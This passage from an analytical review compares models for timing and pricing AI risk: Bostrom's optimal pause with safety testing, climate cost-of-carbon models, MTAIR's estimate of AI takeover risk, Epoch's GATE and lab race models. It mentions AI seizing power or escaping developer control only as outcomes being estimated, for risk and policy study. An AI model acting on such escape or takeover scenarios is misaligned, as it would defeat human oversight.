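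Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. The best pause lasts about nine months if the risk today is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and five years if it is 95 percent. Across eight scenarios and seven starting risks, some pause is best in 44 of the 56 cases, and the best pause is never longer than 6.3 years.

The advice to pause is fairly robust within this set of scenarios, but the length of the pause mostly reflects an assumption about when safety progress slows. In 32 of the 44 cases, the best pause ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. If the initial burst of safety progress lasted two years instead of 1.3, many of the best pauses would be longer too. Bostrom's durations are judgments about how research might go and are not based on data.

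A planner who also controls Phase 1 should often shorten it. Bostrom sums up the pattern of reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the scenario with AGI five years away and a 50 percent risk, the planner would skip Phase 1, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule, at a risk of 26 percent instead of 20.

Bostrom's model assumes that the burst of safety progress is equally large however little preparation comes before it, and that AI poses no danger until the launch. Both assumptions may make haste look better than it is. If AI systems can already cause a catastrophe on the way to AGI, an early pause protects people during years when a late one does not. Gan, who allows for such dangers, finds that an early pause can beat a late one if stronger models don't make safety research much more productive and lessons from earlier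 models still apply to them. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous around the time AGI arrives, and finds that doubling the death rate in Phase 2 leaves many of the pauses unchanged and shortens others.

Better medicine would lengthen the best pause. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI arrived, the best pause in the same scenario would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late.

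### Letting tests decide

A planner who fixes the launch date in advance ignores anything developers learn along the way. In Bostrom's most elaborate version, the planner does not know the system's risk, which is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent when AGI arrives. Each time safety work lowers the true risk by another fifth, developers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

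If the risk falls at the initial rate of 70 percent a year, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the planner's estimate to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The solution is a policy for whether to launch or keep working after every possible run of results, rather than a fixed launch date.

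Testing can shorten or lengthen the wait before launch. In one scenario it cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk at launch. In another, the wait doubles to three years and the risk drops from 15 to 11.5 percent. Testing leaves the planner better off in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 4 percent, partly because Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and rather crude.

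A company could adopt a policy of this kind for its own releases without solving the rest of the planner's problem. It would need tests that predict catastrophe, and Bostrom says tests are valuable only if decision makers are willing and able to act on the results. Unlike a planner, who can always act on them, a company may be unable to if a rival is about to launch.

### Who could choose the pause

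Bostrom concedes that the planner in his model does not exist. He expects technical difficulty and competition to determine most of Phase 1, but in some scenarios company leaders or policymakers may control the pause in Phase 2. In a section named after the theory of second best, he adds that his results do not by themselves support any policy.

Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. By his figures, a lead of 3.6 months would be enough for the first burst of safety research, which removes 30 percent of the risk. Extending the pause to 1.3 years would require a much larger lead, or rivals who also stopped. The planner's answer therefore gives the leading lab a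 reason to use its lead this way, but the lab still has to find out how large that lead is.

A government moratorium could last longer but might also continue after it was no longer needed, especially if it grew out of a popular movement against AI. An international ban with effective inspections would leave fewer places for development to continue, so it would be more likely to become permanent. Bostrom also suggests a smaller measure for use if American and Chinese projects were level. Both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

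Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Four of them can happen without any pause at all:

- Warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, so people stop believing those who gave them.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies competition between countries.
- Some campaigners turn to extremism, and the issue becomes too polarised for careful policy.
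- AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.

Three concern developers who carry on:

- Work moves underground, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security shifts AI into military hands, with less openness and oversight.
- Countries cheat on an international agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

The other seven can follow even if developers comply:

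- The pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people refuse to pause later, when it would help.
- Badly designed rules add paperwork without reducing the danger.
- A recession and general gloom make people more hostile to one another.
- The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could reduce.
- Enforcement requires a powerful apparatus of control, which pushes society towards totalitarianism.
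- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent.

Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these harms and only briefly mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research as an alternative to pausing. One LessWrong reader replied that several items describe a pause that fails, and that a successful one would also stop progress on chips and algorithms. That reply is fair if the question is which policy would be best for the world, but it doesn't help a legislator deciding whether to vote for a particular bill, who needs to know how likely the resulting pause is to fail and what would happen if it did. The list is more useful as a set of questions about a specific proposal than as an argument against pausing in general.

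The planner's result can still be useful for decisions made mainly for other reasons. Bostrom's examples are chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws that make layoffs harder. All of these would probably slow AI a little, and an official weighing them would want to know whether to count that as a benefit or a drawback.

### The dispute over counting only existing people

Even people alive today would disagree about the launch date. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, then under Bostrom's rule someone with ten years left to live should want a launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off, including the poor, would favour an earlier launch, because they have less to lose.

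Most of the criticism on LessWrong was about the people the model leaves out. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to live happy lives and want the world not to end, and that counting only people's own years of life omits both wishes. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum, argued that the choice of ethical view determines the answer in advance. By the same reasoning, he wrote, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. He also pointed out that governments plan many decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

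Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and so worth working out separately. In his opinion, governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on the current population than on nuclear waste, and they leave large debts to the next generation.

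Both sides have a point about governments, but the model's advice changes even when future people get much less than equal weight. Another reader reran the simplest timing model, assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the risk of extinction at launch falls from 19 percent to 6 percent. People alive today lose relatively little from waiting several years past their best date, so even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer delay. This sensitivity is a serious weakness in the model, since most people have some such concern.

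A different objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with the other 3 percent living for 1,400 years. The reader who raised this objection expected almost everyone to find the second deal abhorrent. The first should seem even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the survivors of the second could still have descendants.

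Bostrom answered that the 97 percent figure shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. His later models also allow for the declining value of extra years. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the second deal leaves survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. These are decent reasons to find the second deal worse in some respects, but they don't resolve the earlier disagreement, because they don't explain why the end of all future generations should count for nothing in the first deal.

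The reader also pointed out that more moderate versions still accept large risks. If a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year, the planner in the simplest timing model launches when the risk reaches 32 percent, with a life expectancy of 774 years. Waiting 30 years would reduce the risk to 11 percent and life expectancy to about 610 years. Whether the longer wait is better depends almost entirely on how much humanity's survival is worth beyond the lives of people now alive.

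In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom had told Kulveit that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it, much as a patient can use a doctor's analysis and still make the final decision. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but the person who uses it may be a lab's chief executive, who would be deciding for everyone else too.

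Häggström worries that policymakers and lab leaders will take the paper literally. People at frontier labs have noticed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it within days in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026), and remarked that critics might compare a pause at the last moment to catching a falling knife. But no law, official decision or company policy is known to rely on the paper, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued for something close to the opposite of "swift to harbor". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities now, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

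## Large simulation models: the record in climate policy and the first versions for AI

Governments sometimes use planner models, though they have not acted on Jones's or Bostrom's advice. The best evidence comes from climate policy, where economists have built such models for more than 30 years and American agencies used them in regulations for well over a decade. The agencies took a single number from the models, a price for a ton of carbon dioxide, and never adopted a planner's whole plan.

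### How DICE turns emissions into a price

The best-known climate model of this kind is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus developed around 1990. Economists call it an integrated assessment model because it joins a model of the economy to one of the climate. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) describes a recent version.

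DICE moves forward in five-year steps. Production causes emissions, part of which stays in the atmosphere and traps heat, and the temperature rises after a lag. Warming of T degrees above the pre-industrial level then destroys a share of world output equal to

Ω = 0.003467·T²,

which is 3.1 percent at 3 °C and 12.5 percent at 6 °C. People consume or invest whatever remains after these losses and the cost of cutting emissions. To score a path of emissions, the model adds up

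L · c^(1−φ)/(1−φ) · (1 + ρ)^(−t)

over all periods t. Here L is the population and c is consumption per person. The curvature φ is 1.5, and ρ, set at 1 percent a year, discounts the welfare of later generations.

The planner chooses how fast to cut emissions. Under the best plan, warming reaches 2.7 °C in 2100, compared with 3.8 °C under 2023 policies. The gain is worth $107 trillion, a little less than one year's world output. The plan assumes that every country takes part from 2025 and charges the same carbon price, an assumption Barrage and Nordhaus call "optimistic in the extreme".

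Calculating the social cost of carbon requires no such cooperation. The modeller runs DICE with existing policies, adds one ton of emissions E in a given year and records how far total welfare W falls. Dividing this loss by the welfare that one more dollar of consumption C would bring in the same year converts it into money:

SCC = −(∂W/∂E) / (∂W/∂C).

The price for a ton emitted in 2020 is $61. An agency writing a rule on refrigerators can multiply this price by the tons the rule would save, without deciding how warm the planet should get. A hypothetical rule that costs $100 million and prevents a million tons of emissions would fail a cost-benefit test at $61 a ton but pass easily at $190.

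The price lets a single actor judge its own options by the planner's aim, the welfare of the whole world. This works unusually well for carbon because a ton does the same harm whoever emits it, and that harm depends little on what everyone else does. If the whole world followed the planner's best path, the price would fall only from $61 to $53. The agency still has to allow for responses, such as factories moving abroad, when it estimates how many tons the rule saves. In the invented example of the three labs, by contrast, one lab's decision to wait was worth 4 points or minus 0.5, depending on what its rivals did.

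### The official American figure

In 2008, a federal appeals court prompted the first official use by ruling that the agency in charge of fuel-economy standards could not leave carbon out of its calculations, since the value of reducing emissions was "certainly not zero". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then began to use a carbon price in its own analyses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*. In 2009, the Obama administration convened a working group of agencies to agree on common figures, and the group averaged the results of DICE and two other models.

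| Year | Main figure per ton | Discount rate | Losses counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2017 | About $1 to $7 | 7% and 3% | In the United States only |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% | Worldwide |
| 2025 | None | | |

The 2021 figure comes from the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021). The $190 figure comes from EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) and was the agency's own estimate, not a government-wide one set by the working group.

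In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. That May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025). He told agencies that occasions to put a dollar value on emissions would be "few to none". Even if a court required an agency to count its emissions, he wrote, the agency should not convert them into money, because the uncertainties were too great. In February 2026, Trump also revoked the endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health, which had created the legal duty to regulate them. Tandon, Keating and colleagues expected several lawsuits (*What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, 2026).

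Even so, no other planner model in economics has a clearer record of policy uptake. Agencies published its carbon price in the analyses behind their rules, and that price could determine whether a rule passed a cost-benefit test. When the first Trump administration weakened fuel-economy standards, the change passed at the administration's own low carbon price and would have failed at the previous one. But officials who wanted the weaker standards also had a reason to want the lower price, which shows the weakness of this kind of evidence.

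### What moved the number

The rise from $21 to $51 was smaller than it looks. The 2010 estimate of $21 was for a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars. For a ton emitted in 2020, the group had already estimated $26, because later emissions do more damage in a warmer and richer world. Updates to the three models, most of them in 2013, raised this to about $42, and inflation accounts for the rest.

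The next rise came mainly from the discount rate. At 3 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $5 today, and at 2 percent it counts as $14. The working group's 2021 estimate was $51 at 3 percent and $76 at 2.5 percent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Social Cost of Carbon Gets an Interim Update*. EPA's 2023 estimate was $120 at 2.5 percent and $190 at 2 percent. So newer science and economics multiplied the figure by about 1.6, and the lower discount rate multiplied it by about 2.4. In DICE, the price of a ton emitted in 2020 rises from $33 at a discount rate of 5 percent to $429 at 1 percent.

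Damage estimates matter almost as much. The 3.1 percent loss at 3 °C in DICE combines 1.6 percent from published studies, 1 percent from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5 percent that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgment for what the studies leave out. Some economists put the total loss near 9 percent. With that damage function, the price under the planner's best policy rises from $53 to $132.

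The first Trump administration's low figures came mostly from counting only losses inside the United States, and partly from using a discount rate as high as 7 percent. Whether to count losses abroad depends on whose welfare matters, but also on strategy. The working group argued that a country that counts the harm it does to others is better placed to ask them to do the same, and Americans gain when other countries cut their emissions. DICE cannot show how far other governments do respond in this way, so that question calls for an actor analysis.

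### False precision, or zero?

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made the best-known case against these models in *Climate Change Policy* (2013), where he argued that their apparent precision was an illusion. He wrote that modellers choose some inputs, such as the discount rate, more or less arbitrarily, even though these inputs have huge effects on the result, and that the damage functions had no basis in theory or data. He also considered the models almost useless for estimating the chance of a climate catastrophe, which he saw as the main reason for a high carbon price.

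Barrage and Nordhaus concede much of this. They put a "warning label" on the damage function, which they fitted to warming of between 1 and 4 °C. Only the physical half of DICE has passed a real test. They report that the 1992 version predicted the carbon dioxide concentration and temperature of 2015 almost exactly. But it put world output in 2100 at $109 trillion, compared with $774 trillion in the 2023 model, though a change in how they convert currencies accounts for much of the difference. They call the history of their output projections "a complete disaster".

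The main reply is that agencies still have to decide, and a benefit left out of the calculation counts as zero. Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, raised this objection to Clark's guidance in a news report reprinted in *Carbon ostrich of climate change* (2025). The objection is strong against Clark, since a rule's costs would still appear in dollars, but weak against Pindyck, who never proposed zero. Pindyck suggested starting with the government's own figure as a rough and politically acceptable carbon tax, and later derived prices of $80 to $100 or more by surveying experts about the chance of extreme losses. By contrast, Michaels, Dayaratna and Lewis (2021) told the White House budget office that agencies should not base any policy on the government's figure.

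The price is robust enough for some decisions but not others. In DICE, a rule that costs $20 a ton passes a cost-benefit test at every discount rate from 1 to 5 percent, provided that losses abroad count. Whether a rule that costs $100 a ton passes depends on the discount rate, and no experiment can settle which rate is right. Governments can also avoid estimating damage by choosing an emissions limit first and basing carbon values on the cost of meeting it, as British officials have done since 2009.

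The American figure remained politically vulnerable even after the science behind it improved. In comments on the 2021 estimates, EPRI (2021), a research institute for the electricity industry, complained that agencies had made the number politically unstable by releasing new values in final rules without inviting comments. EPA then put its 2023 estimates through public comment and outside review. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), one of the reviewers, Maureen Cropper, called the estimates a "huge advance". The White House abandoned the whole approach a little over a year later.

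### MTAIR: mapping the whole argument

AI researchers have built large models too. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which began with funding from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, set out to draw the entire debate about catastrophic AI risk as one diagram and then attach probabilities to it. Each box in the diagram is a disputed question, such as how fast hardware will improve or whether a certain line of safety research will work. An arrow between two boxes means the answer to one should change the probability of the other. The arrows lead to catastrophes, such as an AI system seizing power or people gradually losing control. With numbers in every box, software could draw random values many times and count how often each catastrophe happened.

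The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents the map and a first software version that could take such numbers. Getting the numbers from experts was harder because they disagreed about what basic terms meant. The team therefore designed an exercise in which experts would first sort cards with the terms into groups and explain their choices.

A later article from the project, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, includes numbers but covers a much smaller argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the risk of an AI takeover into six propositions, including that dangerous systems will be feasible to build by 2070, that someone will deploy them and that people will fail to stop them. Multiplying his probabilities gives a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The median among the researchers who reviewed his argument was 9.15 percent,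 but their estimates varied widely. In the distribution that the modellers fitted to their answers, half of experts would put the risk below 1 percent and a tenth would put it above 15 percent.

When the modellers added more uncertainty to each of Carlsmith's six numbers, the median risk fell from 5 percent to under 1 percent. The median can fall in this way even if the average risk stays the same. Suppose that a catastrophe requires two events, each with a probability of 50 percent, so that the risk is 25 percent. If each probability is instead equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, the risk is equally likely to be 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent. The median is now 9 percent, but the average is still 25 percent, and the average is what matters for a decision.

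MTAIR's builders offer the later model as a starting point for others, not as a definitive one. They also doubt that anyone could credibly calculate expected utility from an average of such divergent opinions. No government or company is known to have based a decision on either version. Even if the 9 percent figure were trustworthy, it would be hard to act on, because it is the total risk and a decision maker needs to know how much a particular action would change that risk.

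The article's own example of a successful model concerns old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with them. A model built around the specific options and each side's objectives led 20 of 22 organisations to agree on one plan, which California's legislature passed into law almost unanimously. This account comes from advocates of such models, but it does show a difference from MTAIR, since the platform model compared actions the state could take.

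### GATE: the best investment in a world without danger

The research organisation Epoch AI built a model much closer to DICE. In *GATE* (2025), a planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on better chips and algorithms. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of human work, which raises output and pays for still more computing power. The planner chooses the path of investment that gives a representative household the most benefit from its consumption over time.

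In the default run, the best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion announced for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The world economy then grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, consider extremely unlikely. They therefore tested assumptions that would slow investment and growth. If AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and investors are unsure how much work AI can automate, initial investment falls from 24 to 15 percent of world output. If displaced workers also find no other work, growth still reaches 12 percent a year once AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

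Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing far too little in AI, though they add that this must be weighed against AI's negative externalities. Those externalities could reverse the conclusion. In Jones's first model, a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction was enough to make the best amount of AI zero. GATE leaves out catastrophes, so it resembles DICE without the damage function. Users can cap the size of training runs to represent regulation, but because large runs carry no danger in the model, it can be used to estimate only the cap's costs and not its safety benefits.

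When Epoch AI announced *GATE* (2025), it recommended treating the results as a qualitative description of how AI might develop, not as precise predictions. According to the paper, the team used a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. As a result, the model cannot represent a company that rushes or withholds a release because of a rival. The team also left out AI's effect on other research, partly because including it would make consumption grow without limit in many runs and make the planner's problem very hard to solve.

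Officials use Epoch AI's work, but apparently not its GATE model. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) lists briefings for members of the US Congress and consultations with the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. It lists economists and researchers as users of GATE but mentions no official decision that drew on the model. By contrast, a policy specialist reports that a study of Germany's AI strategy, which relied heavily on Epoch AI's database of computing clusters, informed conversations with senior policymakers.

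### What a price for AI danger would need

An AI counterpart of the carbon price would be the expected harm from one more unit of something that companies buy or do, such as computing power for training frontier models. The formula would be the same as for carbon, with computing power in place of emissions. A government could charge this amount as a tax on chips, or a regulator could use it to compare the costs and benefits of a rule.

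The main obstacle is estimating how much a training run adds to the risk of extinction, rather than valuing the lives at stake. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A training run that added one in a million to the risk of extinction would impose an expected cost of $3.4 billion on Americans alone. If it added one in a billion, the cost would be $3.4 million, a very small sum for a frontier lab. Nobody has measured the added risk, so we don't know which figure is closer to the truth or whether both are far off.

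Simulation models of AI lack a measurement of how much hazard one more unit of AI activity adds. Climate scientists can observe how emissions change the concentration of carbon dioxide and the temperature, but there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate a rate. AI activity also has no unit as uniform as a ton of carbon dioxide, because the same chips can train a weather model or a system that escapes its developers' control.

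Pindyck's survey method would not avoid this problem if applied to AI. He divided the expected loss from an extreme climate outcome by the emission cuts that experts thought would prevent it, which gives an average cost per ton. For AI, the numerator would be an estimate of total risk like those in MTAIR, though those estimates vary widely. The denominator would be the amount of slowing or safety work needed to avert the catastrophe. That amount depends on how productive safety work is, which has not been measured and which Jones's spending estimate also depends on.

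For harms short of catastrophe, it may be possible to estimate the damage in dollars. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes a method that starts with specific scenarios, such as a type of cyberattack. For each scenario, it combines how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then estimate how much an AI model with given test results would raise each figure. The method produces a probability that yearly damage will exceed some dollar amount. A regulator could use this directly in a cost-benefit analysis, and insurers' records of past attacks would offer some check on it.

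Even with a good estimate of the hazard per unit, the price could be positive for one lab and negative for another. An extra ton of carbon dioxide always adds to the total, but a careful lab that buys more chips might add danger through its own models and reduce it by keeping a reckless rival out of the lead. Working out whether a lab's price is positive or negative requires a model of how the labs respond to one another.

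## Race models: what one lab's restraint can achieve

A race model replaces the planner with several developers, each of which chooses how fast or how carefully to work based on what the others do. The modeller usually looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. The modeller can then change one developer's behaviour and work out how its rivals would respond.

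### Safety traded for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes one of the earliest race models for AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

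Suppose that no team knows any capabilities, even its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n. Gain and loss are equal when

s = μ/(en),

and the teams take full precautions if this exceeds 1. Adding teams lowers s, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own carelessness.

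Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, so that differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

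A team that knows it is weak gambles to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows, because with any more care the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. Two evenly matched teams would take no precautions at all. (If skill and enmity both matter little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.)

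More teams mean more risk when the teams know everything or nothing about capabilities. Adding teams can lower the risk, however, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. In their model, with two ignorant teams and μ = 1, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero. But nobody knows how to measure e or μ for real companies. Each team in the model also chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot slow down first and see whether the others follow.

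### Gan's model of the takeoff period

Gan adds time and numbers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the takeoff period, in which capability rises from 0 (AI that automates machine learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field).

Each lab's compute doubles every six months, however the lab uses it. The lab puts a fixed share x of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and the rest into serving customers. Quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles the pace of progress. Better models also speed up research, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. Safety knowledge grows steadily, and each year of growth cuts the hazard at every later capability level by 64 percent. At full speed, state hazard and step hazard each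 account for half of the danger.

At full speed, with half of all compute going into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The first half of the capability gain takes 15 months and the second half takes three, and three quarters of the hazard falls in those last three months. A lab that halves its research share finishes takeoff in 22 months, only four months later, because it reaches the later levels with more compute.

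Gan defines the value of a month, V, as how much one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard. V is negative if safety research makes too little progress in that month.

### What a month of delay must achieve

Suppose a common rule makes every lab arrive a month later. All rewards also come a month later, which reduces the labs' joint payoff by a fraction r, the monthly discount rate. One lab still wins the commercial prize for leadership, so the group doesn't otherwise lose any of that prize. Cumulative hazard falls by V, which raises the expected joint payoff by a fraction V. The delay is worthwhile for the labs as a group when V is at least r.

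Now suppose that one of N identical labs considers a month's delay by itself. Its own models create only one Nth of the total hazard, so the delay removes V/N. The lab loses r from discounting, and it also becomes less likely to win the prize. In the model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. If all the labs start level, a month's delay therefore lowers one lab's chance of winning by about κ(N − 1)/N². When the prize makes up a share π of everything the labs stand to own, this costs the lab a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff. The delay is worthwhile for the lab if

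V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent and π at one half. A κ of 0.075 means that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5. Under a common rule, a month of delay is then justified only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for the prize for 7.5.

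| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

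The common rule in the fifth row is close to a ban on capability research in the early years. Because compute keeps doubling, even 0.06 percent of it eventually exceeds a lab's entire stock at the start of the period. Labs probably would not keep buying chips at this pace if they could use so few of them for research. A government could more plausibly enforce what the last row describes, but that achieves less than half the reduction in risk.

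### When one lab slows alone

Gan then holds one of the three labs at a low research share and lets the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three must | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

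Most of the fall in risk from 75 to 57 percent comes from the restrained lab's own share of the danger. If the rivals had not slowed at all, the risk would still have dropped to 61 percent. By Gan's formulas, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, whereas under the common rule all three payoffs more than triple.

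A lab that cares only about its own payoff will therefore not slow down alone, but it will accept a rule that binds everyone. A lab that cares about everybody should conclude from the same table that slowing down alone is worthwhile, because an 18-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe is very large, even if it is only 27 percent of what a common rule could achieve.

Two assumptions may make one lab's restraint look more effective than it is. The first is that each lab contributes a third of the hazard, so a lab that slows down removes most of that third. If the danger came mainly from whichever lab was ahead, one lab could remove little of it while the others kept racing. The second is that the labs are equally careful. In the invented example at the start, waiting did harm because a less careful rival took the lead, which cannot happen when all the labs are equally careful.

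Even the direction of the rivals' response is uncertain. If one of N labs holds back slightly, its rivals slow down when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up when it is less. With three labs the cutoff is three times that value, which is exactly the size of Gan's prize, so the rivals don't change their pace at first. If the prize were slightly smaller, they would speed up.

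### How far the numbers can be trusted

The figure of 8.3 percent comes from assumptions rather than data on competition. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into research and then chooses the κ that makes this their best choice. The assumptions about hazard determine the value of a month at that speed, and Gan attributes to the contest whatever part of that value discounting and the hazard externality do not explain. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk are judgments by the AI Futures Project. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, a racing lab requires 1.7 percent a month, about seven times as much as under a common rule, and the rule lowers the risk from 25 percent to 4 percent.

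The method fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes a 50 percent research share the labs' best choice. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it reduces exposure more. This is a serious gap because the median forecasts that Gan cites for this period run from 9 to 18 months. Even so, the main conclusion holds. With κ kept at 0.075 and a nine-month takeoff, the labs put 95 percent of their compute into research and the risk is 77 percent, compared with 10 percent under a common rule.

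The method also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs past the 50 percent share even without a contest. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though they do not assume a fast takeoff.

The share of the problem attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Making the prize independent of speed lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39 percent of the common rule's reduction. Both figures are correct because the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times the relative weight to every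 reason for hurrying.

The intermediate risk figures are more useful to a government than these percentages. If it could share out the prize regardless of who came first, the risk would be 12 percent. If it could make labs fully liable for the danger they add, the risk would be 33 percent. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the same policies lead to about 10 and 8 percent, so liability becomes the better policy. The ranking therefore depends on the full-speed risk, but a common rule does better than either policy in both cases.

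The results also depend on how productive safety research is. If it produced no knowledge, even a common rule would not slow the labs down. If it is 25 percent more productive than Gan assumes, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed. But they speed up in response, which raises the risk to 66 percent.

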